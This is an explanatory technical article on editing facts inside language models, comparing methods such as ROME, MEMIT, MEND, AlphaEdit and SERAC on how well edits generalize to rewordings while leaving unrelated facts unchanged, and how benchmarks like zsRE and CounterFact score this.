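# The trade-off between generalization and locality in editing facts inside language models

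## What an edit must change, what it must leave alone, and how both are scored

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a language model after training. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can look up a single fact there and retype it. An editing method instead adjusts some of the parameters, or attaches an extra component to the model, so that the answer to a particular question changes. Researchers then check that the new answer also appears when the question is reworded (generalization) and that the answers to other questions stay the same (locality). In many experiments, methods that do well on one of these do worse on the other.

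Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave an example that illustrates both requirements. They edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with the deliberately false statement "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Curie was a physicist. A successful edit should make the model place Curie in medicine however the prompt is worded, including indirect prompts such as "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who". It should not change what the model says about Robert Millikan, another physicist.

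Most of the methods that the paper tested failed in some way. After one kind of fine-tuning, the model described Curie as developing vaccines in reply to one prompt and as discovering radium in reply to another, so the edit was too narrow. After an edit with MEND, a method in which a second network predicts the change to the weights, the model described Millikan as working in medicine too, so that edit was too wide. It was also too narrow, because the model still described Curie as collaborating with the physicist Henri Becquerel to discover the neutron. This is a first hint that the two failures are not simply opposite ends of one scale. After an edit with ROME, the method that the paper introduced, the model described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine, and its description of Millikan did not change.

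Here, an edit leaves a fact alone if it preserves the model's earlier output about that fact, even if the output was false. For example, the unedited GPT-2 XL wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer, and the ROME-edited model still placed him in astronomy, which counts as a success. Some locality tests score this kind of preservation and others score truth, and mixing the two causes much of the confusion in published numbers.

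### Facts as triples, and the case for editing them

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Pierre Curie, area of work, physics). An edit keeps the subject and relation and swaps the object. In their survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write an edit as (s, r, o → o\*), where o is the old object and o\* the new one.

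Language models need updating because facts continually go out of date. The survey's own example, which replaces Trump with Biden as president of the United States, is now outdated. Retraining a large model for each such change is far too expensive. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, is cheaper, but Wang and colleagues point out that it changes the parameters without constraint, so the model may overfit to the new data and lose knowledge it had. Editing can be very fast by comparison. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) timed ten edits to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J at about half a second for MEND and two and a half to three minutes for ROME. Those times exclude preparation. MEND needed over seven hours of training beforehand, and ROME needs statistics that can take hours or days to compute.

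### Three definitions

Yao and colleagues also gave the definitions that much later work follows. Let f<sub>θ</sub> be the original model and f<sub>θe</sub> the edited one. The edit is a pair (x<sub>e</sub>, y<sub>e</sub>) of a prompt and a new answer that the original model does not give. The equivalence neighbourhood N(x<sub>e</sub>, y<sub>e</sub>) contains rewordings of the prompt, and the set O(x<sub>e</sub>, y<sub>e</sub>) contains inputs unrelated to the edit.

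Reliability is the average accuracy on the edit prompt itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\{(x_e,y_e)\}}\;\mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f_{\theta_e}(y'\mid x)=y\}$$

The bold 1 equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise, the arg max gives the model's most probable answer, and E takes the average. The formula therefore measures how often the edited model's top answer is the new one.

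Generalization is the same quantity over the rewordings:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim N(x_e,y_e)}\;\mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f_{\theta_e}(y'\mid x)=y\}$$

Locality is the rate at which the edited model agrees with the original on unrelated inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim O(x_e,y_e)}\;\mathbf{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(y\mid x)=f_{\theta}(y\mid x)\}$$

Read literally, this last formula requires identical probabilities, but Yao and colleagues explain it as the share of predictions that stay unchanged. It compares the model's predictions with its own earlier ones, not with correct answers, so an unedited model scores 100% by definition.

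Generalization and locality scores are informative only together, because either is trivial to maximize alone. A method that does nothing has perfect locality, and a method that makes the model answer "medicine" to every question has perfect reliability and generalization on the Curie edit.

The definitions also don't specify which questions belong in N. In practice, researchers fill it with rewordings of the edited question and leave out facts that follow from the edit. If an edit changes Curie's field to medicine, for example, N would not include a question about his Nobel Prize in Physics. Many papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity".

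### The two standard datasets

Most editing papers report results on zsRE and CounterFact, and *KLOD* (2026) is a recent example that uses both.

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began as a question-answering dataset, and researchers later adapted it for editing. Each record in the version that Meng and colleagues used has one fact to insert, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact. Their sample record sets the answer to "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" to 1958, rewords the question once, and then tests the model on "When did the wave hill walk off end". The facts to insert are true. The paraphrases come from back-translation, in which software translates a question into another language and back. The unrelated questions come at random from Natural Questions, a separate question-answering collection.

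The generalization score on zsRE tests an edit only with reworded questions, so it doesn't show whether the model can use the new fact in other kinds of text. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that the model failed to produce about 70% of facts successfully edited in question form when the prompt was an unfinished sentence, such as "Martha Neumark was born on". Much of what a model learns from a zsRE edit may therefore be how to answer one question.

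Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder than earlier benchmarks, which often understated the difficulty of editing by testing edits to answers that the model already assigned a high probability. Each of its 21,919 records has a false fact to insert, two paraphrase prompts, ten neighbourhood prompts and some prompts for generating free text. Because the facts are false, the model initially assigns them a low probability, which the edit has to raise substantially.

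The neighbourhood prompts matter most for locality. For example, one record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. Its ten neighbourhood prompts are about other organizations with headquarters in Ankara, including the Turkish Red Crescent and the airline AnadoluJet. These neighbours come from a query of Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and the same old object. They were chosen on the reasoning that such subjects lie close to the edited one in the model's internal representation, so an edit is more likely to affect facts about them than a random fact.

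### Comparing two objects, or comparing before and after

The datasets come with scoring rules that differ more than their shared terms suggest. In the original CounterFact scheme, an edit counts as reliable if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, P[o\*] > P[o]. The same rule applies to paraphrases. For neighbourhood prompts, the old object is still correct, so it must have the higher probability. All three tests compare only these two objects.

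Suppose the unedited model completes "The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in" with Ankara, and after the Gazi University edit its top completion is Istanbul, with Ankara second and Glasgow far behind. The edit passes the original CounterFact test on this prompt because Ankara is still more probable than Glasgow, but it fails under the definition of Yao and colleagues because the prediction changed. Conversely, if the unedited model already gave Glasgow a higher probability than the correct answer for some neighbour, an edit that changes nothing fails the CounterFact test and passes the before-and-after one. This is why unedited models get less than 100 on the CounterFact neighbourhood score, with GPT-2 XL at 78.1 and GPT-J at 83.0.

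Published scores for the same method can therefore suggest different trade-offs. For ROME on GPT-J with CounterFact, Meng and colleagues report 99.1 for generalization and 78.9 for locality, while Yao and colleagues report 86.63 and 93.61. The higher generalization score makes sense under the two-object rule, since the new object only has to be more probable than one alternative, not the rest of the vocabulary. The locality score of 78.9 is only about four points below the unedited model's, so the two locality scores are closer than they look.

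Experiments by separate teams could also differ in other ways. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, offer a cleaner comparison because they scored edited models under both kinds of rule. They kept only CounterFact records that the model answered correctly before editing, so an unedited model scores 100 on locality under either rule. After 1,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 with AlphaEdit, a method that tries to shield existing facts, locality was 72.7 when they compared two probabilities and 31.0 when every token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer had to be the model's top choice. Their own method scored 84.4 and 74.2, so its lead over AlphaEdit was about 12 points under the first rule and 43 under the second. After 5,000 edits, the gap between the rules was wider, and their method scored 83.2 and 19.5.

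The two-object comparison evidently misses a lot of damage after many edits. The stricter rule is closer to what a user would notice, since users see the top answer and not how the model ranks two candidates.

Papers score locality differently, even on the same dataset. On zsRE, *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) compares the edited model's output with the dataset's answers, while *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) compares it with the model's original output. In *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), Hsueh, Huang and colleagues complain that studies of editing's side effects use inconsistent metrics, and the complaint still holds. Locality scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same rule.

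### Why zsRE hardly registers spillover

On zsRE, Meng and colleagues measured locality as accuracy on the unrelated fact. The unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2, and the seven editors they tested all scored between 23.2 and 24.9. Plain fine-tuning had the lowest score but did little harm by this measure, falling just one point below the unedited model. On CounterFact, it cut the same model's neighbourhood score from 78.1 to 40.4.

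Their explanation is that zsRE draws its unrelated questions from a huge space of possible facts, while the unintended effects of an edit mostly fall on related subjects. An edit about a Swiss tank seldom changes a model's answers about a randomly drawn topic such as the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike at an Australian cattle station. This is surely part of the reason, but the two datasets also differ in the kind of edit and in the scoring rule, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the choice of questions.

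The scoring rule probably matters a good deal. If a model answers only 24% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing, accuracy can miss many of the changes an edit causes, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score the same. Park and colleagues found that LLaMA3 often opens its reply with a word like "the" instead of the short answer in the dataset. When they kept only the records for which the unedited model produced the dataset's answers, including those to the locality questions, 144 of 19,086 remained. They therefore compared the edited model's replies with its replies before editing. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the first token was unchanged in only 31.2% of replies to zsRE's locality questions. Exact matching also counts harmless rewordings as failures, but the result is still far from "no change".

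Random questions can also reveal damage from a single edit, at least from a crude method, if the test measures whether predictions change rather than whether they are correct. Yao and colleagues compared GPT-J's predictions before and after editing, and found that zsRE locality was 37.24 for unconstrained fine-tuning and 99.19 for ROME.

A steady accuracy score on zsRE's unrelated facts rules out a broken model but reveals very little about spillover to neighbouring facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) applied 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J. With ROME, which was designed for one edit at a time, accuracy on the unrelated facts fell from 27.0 to 0.9. With MEMIT, the paper's own method for mass edits, it fell only to 26.6. But 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT lowered the neighbourhood score from 83.5 to 73.7.

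### One number for two failures

Since neither generalization nor locality means much alone, Meng and colleagues summarized each CounterFact result in a single score, the harmonic mean of reliability (R), generalization (G) and the neighbourhood score (L):

$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{R}+\frac{1}{G}+\frac{1}{L}}$$

A harmonic mean is pulled towards its lowest input, so a method cannot make up for very poor locality with perfect reliability. Later papers still use it, but it does not distinguish one kind of failure from another, as two fine-tuning baselines on GPT-2 XL show. Plain fine-tuning adjusts one layer's weights until the model gives the new answer. The norm-limited version does the same but keeps every weight within a small fixed distance of its original value.

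| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact | Reliability | Generalization | Neighbourhood score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Norm-limited fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |

For plain fine-tuning, the reciprocals sum to 0.0100 + 0.0114 + 0.0248 = 0.0461 after rounding, and three divided by that is about 65.0. The published 65.1 presumably comes from unrounded inputs. For the norm-limited version, the reciprocals sum to 0.0101 + 0.0205 + 0.0142 = 0.0448, which gives 66.9.

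The scores are less than two points apart, but the edited models behave very differently. After plain fine-tuning, the model favours the new fact on most paraphrases but gets most neighbouring subjects wrong. Norm-limited fine-tuning keeps the score on neighbouring subjects close to the unedited model's, only 7.8 points lower, but the model favours the new fact on fewer than half of the paraphrases. The ranking of the two methods also depends on the formula, since an ordinary average would put plain fine-tuning ahead, 76.1 to 72.7.

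## How editing methods write a fact and why the change reaches other facts

Each of the main editing methods has a setting that controls how far an edit reaches. In fine-tuning it is a limit on how much the weights may change, and in other methods it is a term in a loss, a matrix of statistics about ordinary text, or the threshold of a classifier. Settings that change which questions an edit affects have a better chance of improving locality without losing generalization than those that only make the edit larger or smaller.

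### Limiting the size of the change

Plain fine-tuning lowers the loss −log P[o\* | x], which raises the probability of the new object after the edit prompt. Nothing in this loss refers to any other question. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) introduced the norm-limited version, which adds a constraint:

$$\|\theta'-\theta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here θ is the original weights, θ′ the edited weights and ε the limit. Meng and colleagues used an ε of 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL and 0.00005 for GPT-J. A looser limit makes the method more like plain fine-tuning and lets the edited model differ more from the original.

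The limit restricts the whole change, so it protects neighbouring facts but also weakens the edit's effect on paraphrases. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap in generalization between the two versions on GPT-2 XL, because Meng and colleagues edited layer 1 in the plain version and layer 0 in the limited one, after a separate search for each.

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) studied a related penalty on weight changes over long runs of edits. With EMMET, a batch version of ROME, even the best editing score with the penalty was below the score without it. With MEMIT, the penalty improved both editing and the model's performance on other tasks. The paper's conclusion that the penalty "always comes at the trade-off of editability" is therefore too strong.

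### Training a helper network on random questions

MEND starts from the gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning would move the weights for one example. For a single weight matrix and a single token, the gradient is the product of two vectors, one entering the layer and one carrying the error back from its output. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a helper network to modify these two vectors, and the product of the modified vectors becomes the edit. Because the network handles two vectors instead of a whole matrix, it is small enough to use on models with over 10 billion parameters.

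The loss that trains the helper network has two terms:

$$L=c_{\text{edit}}\,L_e+L_{\text{loc}}$$

L<sub>e</sub> is low when the edited model gives the new answer to a paraphrase. L<sub>loc</sub> is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on a different question, a measure of how much the two probability distributions differ. The paper's pseudocode labels the weight c<sub>edit</sub> "edit-locality tradeoff". *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* set this weight to 0.1, while *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) set it to 1.0.

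The question in L<sub>loc</sub> probably matters more than the weight. Mitchell and colleagues drew it at random, so it very likely had nothing to do with the edit. A helper network can do well on such questions without learning to distinguish Curie from Millikan, which is consistent with the MEND edit that made the model place Millikan in medicine. Even after Meng and colleagues trained MEND on CounterFact edits, its neighbourhood score on GPT-2 XL was only 5.5.

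### How ROME writes a fact

ROME computes its edit directly, without a helper network. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, a small two-step network. The first step turns the incoming vector into a key, and a matrix W then turns the key into a value, which the layer passes on. ROME relies on Meng and colleagues' view of W as a memory in which keys identify subjects and values carry stored information about them.

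The ROME paper used causal tracing to find where the model recalls a fact. This involves adding noise to the subject's name in a prompt, which makes the model lose the answer, and then restoring internal states to see which ones bring the answer back. Restoring the MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a large effect. ROME edits the MLP weight matrix W in one of those layers, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

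The first step is to choose the key k\*. ROME runs the model on texts that each consist of a random opening followed by the subject's name, then averages the keys at the name's last token. Averaging over different openings helps the edit hold in different contexts. Without the random openings, the combined CounterFact score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The second step is to find a value v\* that makes the model give the new object. ROME searches for the vector z that minimizes

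$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_{z}[o^*\mid x_j+p]\;+\;D_{KL}\big(P_{z}[\cdot\mid p']\,\|\,P[\cdot\mid p']\big)$$

P<sub>z</sub> is the model's prediction when z replaces the MLP's output at the end of the subject's name. The first term rewards a high probability for the new object when each random opening x<sub>j</sub> is followed by the edit prompt p. The second penalizes any change in how the model continues p′, a prompt of the form "Pierre Curie is a". This penalty is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift", in which the edit changes what the subject is. It doesn't always succeed. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

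The penalty is needed because the key identifies only the subject, so a question about Curie's birthplace can retrieve much the same new value as one about his field. The penalty does not protect facts about Millikan, which depend on the third step for protection.

That step writes the pair into W. ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that gives exactly v\* for k\*, while changing the outputs for existing keys as little as possible in total squared error. The solution is

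$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*}$$

The matrix C records which directions are common among existing keys. There is no list of the keys for every fact a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The inverse C⁻¹ makes the edit smaller along common directions, where it would change the outputs for many existing keys, and allows a larger edit along rare ones. The change to W is rank-one, meaning it is the product of one column vector and one row vector.

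### The share of an edit that reaches another key

The update gives an exact formula for spillover within the edited layer. Multiplying W′ by some other key k gives

$$W'k=Wk+s(k)\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad s(k)=\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*}$$

The edit moves the value for k in the same direction as the value for the edited key k\*, scaled by the share s(k), which is 1 for k\* itself. A good edit needs a share near 1 for paraphrases and near 0 for other subjects.

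Suppose keys have only two dimensions. The edited key is (1, 0), a neighbour's key is n = (0.6, 0.8), and a paraphrase has the key (0.9, 0.436). If C is the identity matrix I, which treats all directions alike, each key's share of the edit is its first coordinate. That is 0.90 for the paraphrase and 0.60 for the neighbour, so even the neighbour receives most of the edit.

If the neighbour's direction is common in ordinary text, so that C = I + 4nnᵀ, then C⁻¹k\* is (0.712, −0.384), and the neighbour's share is (0.712 × 0.6 − 0.384 × 0.8) / 0.712, or about 0.17. The paraphrase's share also falls, to 0.66, because its key lies on the same side of k\* as the neighbour's. A paraphrase with the key (0.9, −0.436), on the other side, would instead see its share rise.

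| Share of the edit | Paraphrase (0.9, 0.436) | Paraphrase (0.9, −0.436) | Neighbour (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = I | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C = I + 4nnᵀ | 0.66 | 1.14 | 0.17 |

How much generalization an edit loses by protecting a neighbour therefore depends on where the paraphrase's key lies. A share above 1 means that the value overshoots its target.

Many paraphrases don't change the key. In GPT-style models, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so "Pierre Curie's area of work is" and "Pierre Curie's expertise is in" produce the same key at the end of the name. If the edit fails on such a paraphrase, it's probably because v\* doesn't work with the new wording. The key does change when different words come before the name, or when the prompt uses another name for the subject.

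In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the same share and measured it between 128 subjects in eleven models. They describe it as a dot product after "whitening", a rescaling that makes all directions equally common. Most shares were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that were not. Larger models tended to have fewer of these. In the first layer of GPT-J, two Russians, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, had a share of 1.00, so an edit there to one man's native language would change the other's too.

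Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also had a share of 1.00 in that layer. Hu and colleagues suggest that subjects with high shares are closely related in meaning, but both pairs of names also end in the same characters. If the keys come from the last token, the shared ending may be the simpler explanation, since in the first layer that token carries little information from the rest of the name. ROME normally edits GPT-J at layer 6, where the overlaps may differ.

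### Protecting old facts in MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME insists on storing the new value exactly. MEMIT, which writes many facts at once, drops that condition and weighs errors on new facts against errors on old ones. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* gives the change to W as

$$\Delta=RK_1^T\,(C_0+K_1K_1^T)^{-1},\qquad C_0=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$$

K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, and R holds the gaps between their target and current values. The weight on old facts is λ, typically 15,000. The method spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), and each layer closes part of the remaining gap.

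For a single edit in a single layer, the formula reduces to storing a fraction q/(1 + q) of the wanted change, where q = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*. If q is 1, the layer stores half. Doubling λ halves q, and the layer then stores only a third. The change at any other key shrinks by the same factor, so the shares relative to the edited key stay as they were in ROME. For a single edit, then, λ acts like the limit in fine-tuning and makes the edit weaker everywhere. With many edits the scaling is less uniform, because the new facts also interfere with each other.

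Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that such weighting is the problem and that an edit should avoid the old keys altogether. They multiply the change Δ by a projection matrix P, which removes every direction the old keys use. If K₀ holds those keys, then ΔPK₀ = 0, so the old values stay the same. They can then focus on fitting the new facts. In the two-dimensional example, projecting out the neighbour's direction reduces the neighbour's share of the change to zero. The two paraphrases then get 0.57 and 1.23 times the change at the edited key, so the stricter protection widens the gap between them.

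In a real model, the old keys use practically every direction to some degree, so an exact projection would leave little or no room for an edit. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the old keys use it, is at most 0.01. Raising this cutoff would leave more room for new facts but protect old ones less. The guarantee is approximate even for the sampled keys, and it doesn't cover facts whose keys the sample represents poorly. These limits may partly explain why locality under AlphaEdit was so low in the strict test by Park and colleagues.

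### Does superposition make the trade-off unavoidable?

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, presents a theorem that perfect locality and perfect generalization are jointly impossible. It concerns models in superposition, which means that they store more features than they have dimensions. Suppose there are n keys w₁, …, w<sub>n</sub> of length about one in d dimensions, with α = n/d greater than 1. Guo assumes that any two keys overlap by at most c/√d, for some constant c. The theorem states that an edit which replaces the value v<sub>i</sub> with v<sub>i</sub>′ must disturb the other values by an average of at least

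$$\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\,\|v_i'-v_i\|\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)$$

Part of this follows from basic linear algebra. If the other keys span the whole space, the edited key is a weighted sum of them. Any change to W that leaves the outputs for all the other keys exactly the same therefore leaves the output for the edited key the same too, so no edit is possible under that constraint.

The numerical bound doesn't follow from the stated assumption. The assumption sets an upper limit on overlaps, but the proof uses c/√d as a lower limit. Even when α is greater than 1, the assumption allows the edited key to be perpendicular to all the others, which then lie in the remaining d − 1 dimensions. In that case, ROME's update with C = I would store the new value without changing the outputs for the other keys. For keys that point in random directions, a disturbance of roughly the stated size is plausible,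 so the bound is better read as a rule of thumb.

The theorem's practical reach is also narrower than its wording suggests. It uses "generalization" to mean storing the new value at one key, which is closer to reliability, and it doesn't cover paraphrases, which have their own keys. With Guo's figures for Llama-2 7B (d = 4,096, c ≈ 1.10 and α ≈ 2.1), the minimum disturbance is only about 0.9% of the change at the edited key, which may be too small to change any answer.

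Guo adds up these disturbances to get an editing budget:

$$K^*=\frac{\tau\sqrt d}{c\,\eta\,(1-1/\alpha)}$$

Here η ≈ 0.87 is the average size of an edit and τ = 0.1 is the disturbance the model can tolerate, which gives a budget of 12.8 edits for Llama-2 7B. The budget depends heavily on τ, rising from 6 to 19 edits as τ goes from 0.05 to 0.15. Guo used the model's retention of facts from TriviaQA, a trivia question set, both to calibrate τ and to test the budget, so agreement between the budget and the test results is weak evidence.

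The value of d is also in question, because the keys that ROME uses come from the wider inner layer of the MLP, which has 11,008 dimensions in Llama-2 7B. Guo's figures imply about 8,600 keys, too few to span that space. The true number may well be larger, but on these figures the impossibility wouldn't apply to the matrix that ROME edits.

Guo's measurements on Llama-2 7B cover edit success and the retention of 5,000 TriviaQA facts:

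| Edits | ROME: edit success | ROME: retention | MEMIT: edit success | MEMIT: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.978 |
| 10 | 0.943 | 0.908 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 15 | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.928 | 0.904 |
| 25 | 0.849 | 0.743 | 0.892 | 0.837 |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.581 | 0.841 | 0.729 |

According to the accompanying text, MEMIT's retention stays above 90% until about 25 edits, but the table shows it just over 90% at 15 edits and at 83.7% at 25. This counts against Guo's prediction that MEMIT would have a budget of about 38 edits, which assumed that editing three layers triples the capacity. The table also shows a steady decline, with no sudden drop near 13 edits. Edit success and retention fall together, which looks more like general damage than a trade-off between them.

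The limit of 13 facts applies to rank-one edits made one after another. Guo found a capacity of about 89 with rank-ten updates, and MEMIT's 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J lowered the neighbourhood score by about ten points. The theorem is a reason to expect some interference from weight edits, but it doesn't establish a general limit of 13 facts.

### Does ROME work because it finds the right place?

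Meng and colleagues presented ROME's success as evidence that causal tracing shows where a model stores its facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work for each fact. They applied ROME at nine different layers to each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each edit, they measured the increase in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

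ROME usually edits GPT-J at layer 6, where the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Facts that seemed to be stored there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. Across layers, layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failure of edits at the last layer, since average success was above 96% at all the others. Tracing did no better at predicting paraphrase or neighbourhood scores.

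Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Their result weakens the claim that ROME is precise because it finds where each fact is stored. That precision seems more likely to come from how ROME builds its key and uses C to steer the change away from common directions. The location still matters, since Meng and colleagues found that generalization and locality were both best, on average, for edits at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers.

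### Leaving the weights alone

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which avoids interference inside the original model's weights by leaving them unchanged. SERAC adds a list of edits, a scope classifier and a second, smaller language model. For each question, the classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies. If the highest estimate is at least 0.5, the smaller model answers, with the question and that edit as its input. Otherwise, the original model answers.

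Raising the threshold above 0.5 would send fewer questions to the small model, which would help locality and hurt generalization. But the two goals conflict only to the extent that the classifier confuses paraphrases with neighbours. If every paraphrase scores above 0.5 and every neighbour scores below it, the method fully achieves both, provided the small model answers correctly.

The classifier's training examples are therefore important. It learns from pairs of edits and questions labelled as in or out of scope, some of them difficult. For example, after an edit to the type of submarine that USS Lawrence was, a true-or-false question about the same ship is in scope, but the same question about USS Sumner is not. Few of MEND's random locality questions are this close to the edit.

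In-context editing puts the new fact into the prompt, with examples of how to use it, so it doesn't change the weights either. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of example in IKE, the best-known version: "copy" examples state the new fact, "update" examples give it in answer to a reworded question, and "retain" examples show a similar fact that should stay the same. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this mixture as a way to satisfy competing constraints. Yao and colleagues point out that the added text may also affect answers to unrelated questions, which makes locality particularly difficult here.

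Protecting other facts more need not reduce generalization, even when the edit is made in a prompt. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a CounterFact edit where the model, given IKE's fixed "retain" examples, answered the original question correctly but not a paraphrase. It answered both correctly when the "retain" examples were chosen for that edit and the "copy" and "update" examples stayed the same. In a second case, the model answered both questions wrongly with IKE, probably because the examples mixed facts about languages into an edit about a location. With examples about locations alone, it answered both correctly.

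## How strongly the two scores trade off in experiments

In some experiments, a method loses about a point of locality for every point of generalization it gains. In others, a method scores above 95 on both. Much of this variation comes from differences in the number of edits made to the model, the scoring rule and the editor's training examples.

### One edit at a time on GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022 and compared it with earlier methods on 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL. Both scores in the table below use the two-object rule, which compares only the probabilities of the new and old objects. The table also includes Knowledge Neurons, which changes a few neurons that seem to carry the fact, and KE, a helper-network method that predates MEND.

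| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact | Generalization | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Norm-limited fine-tuning | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| KE | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| KE trained on CounterFact | 95.8 | 6.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Excluding ROME, the methods that generalize better mostly do worse on neighbours. The trade-off is clearest for MEND, where training on CounterFact edits raised generalization by 31.6 points and lowered the neighbourhood score by 32.4. But some differences between methods aren't trade-offs, as plain fine-tuning beat the standard version of MEND on both scores.

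ROME largely avoided the trade-off. Its generalization score was within a point of the best, and its neighbourhood score was only 2.7 points below the unedited model's. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with norm-limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, though they found it somewhat less fluent.

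A later test of ROME on the same model found weaker generalization. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the new object was among the model's five most probable predictions after a paraphrase. By this measure, ROME scored 46.7 for generalization on GPT-2 XL but 83.8 on GPT-J.

The change of rule can't explain the whole drop. In the 2022 experiment, the new object was on average 62.7 percentage points more probable than the old one after a paraphrase. A token outside the top five can have a probability of at most one sixth, so the new object must have been in the top five at least 55% of the time to produce that average. The two teams' setups must have differed in some other way too.

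### The same dataset on GPT-J

Yao and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in 2023, again mostly with single edits. They used the stricter rules, which are based on the model's top prediction.

| GPT-J on CounterFact | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 99.90 | 97.53 | 1.02 |
| T-Patcher | 100.00 | 83.98 | 8.37 |
| IKE | 99.61 | 72.67 | 35.57 |
| MEND | 73.80 | 74.20 | 93.75 |
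| MEMIT | 99.90 | 73.13 | 97.17 |
| ROME | 99.80 | 86.63 | 93.61 |
| SERAC | 99.78 | 99.41 | 98.89 |

ROME and MEMIT show a trade-off, with ROME scoring 13.5 points higher than MEMIT on generalization and 3.6 points lower on locality. But SERAC, which doesn't change the model's weights and uses a classifier to decide when an edit applies, beat both methods on both scores.

SERAC's result depends heavily on its training data. Yao and colleagues trained it on the benchmarks' own training sets. When Chen and colleagues trained it on UniEdit, a different collection of facts, it scored 43.9 for generalization and 81.3 for locality on GPT-J with CounterFact, even though their top-five rule is more lenient. Adding 512 training examples from each of three other benchmarks, including CounterFact, raised the scores to 69.0 and 88.2. SERAC's scores in the table therefore show only that an editor can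 do well on both measures when it has learned from edits like the ones in the test.

Which of a method's two scores is higher can also depend on the model. T-Patcher adds a neuron to the last layer for each mistake it corrects. On GPT-J it generalized well but had very poor locality, while on T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, it scored 21.73 for generalization and 85.09 for locality.

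### Two different methods called FT-L

The FT-L scores of 97.53 and 1.02 seem to contradict the 2022 results. Meng and colleagues tested norm-limited fine-tuning, which they called FT+L, on the same model and dataset, and it scored 47.9 for generalization and 78.6 for locality.

The main cause is how fine-tuning was implemented. Yao and colleagues explain in an appendix that they always fine-tuned without a norm constraint and that they changed layer 21. Meng and colleagues used the same settings for plain fine-tuning on GPT-J, which scored 96.6 for generalization and 10.3 for locality. Their norm-constrained version changed layer 0 instead.

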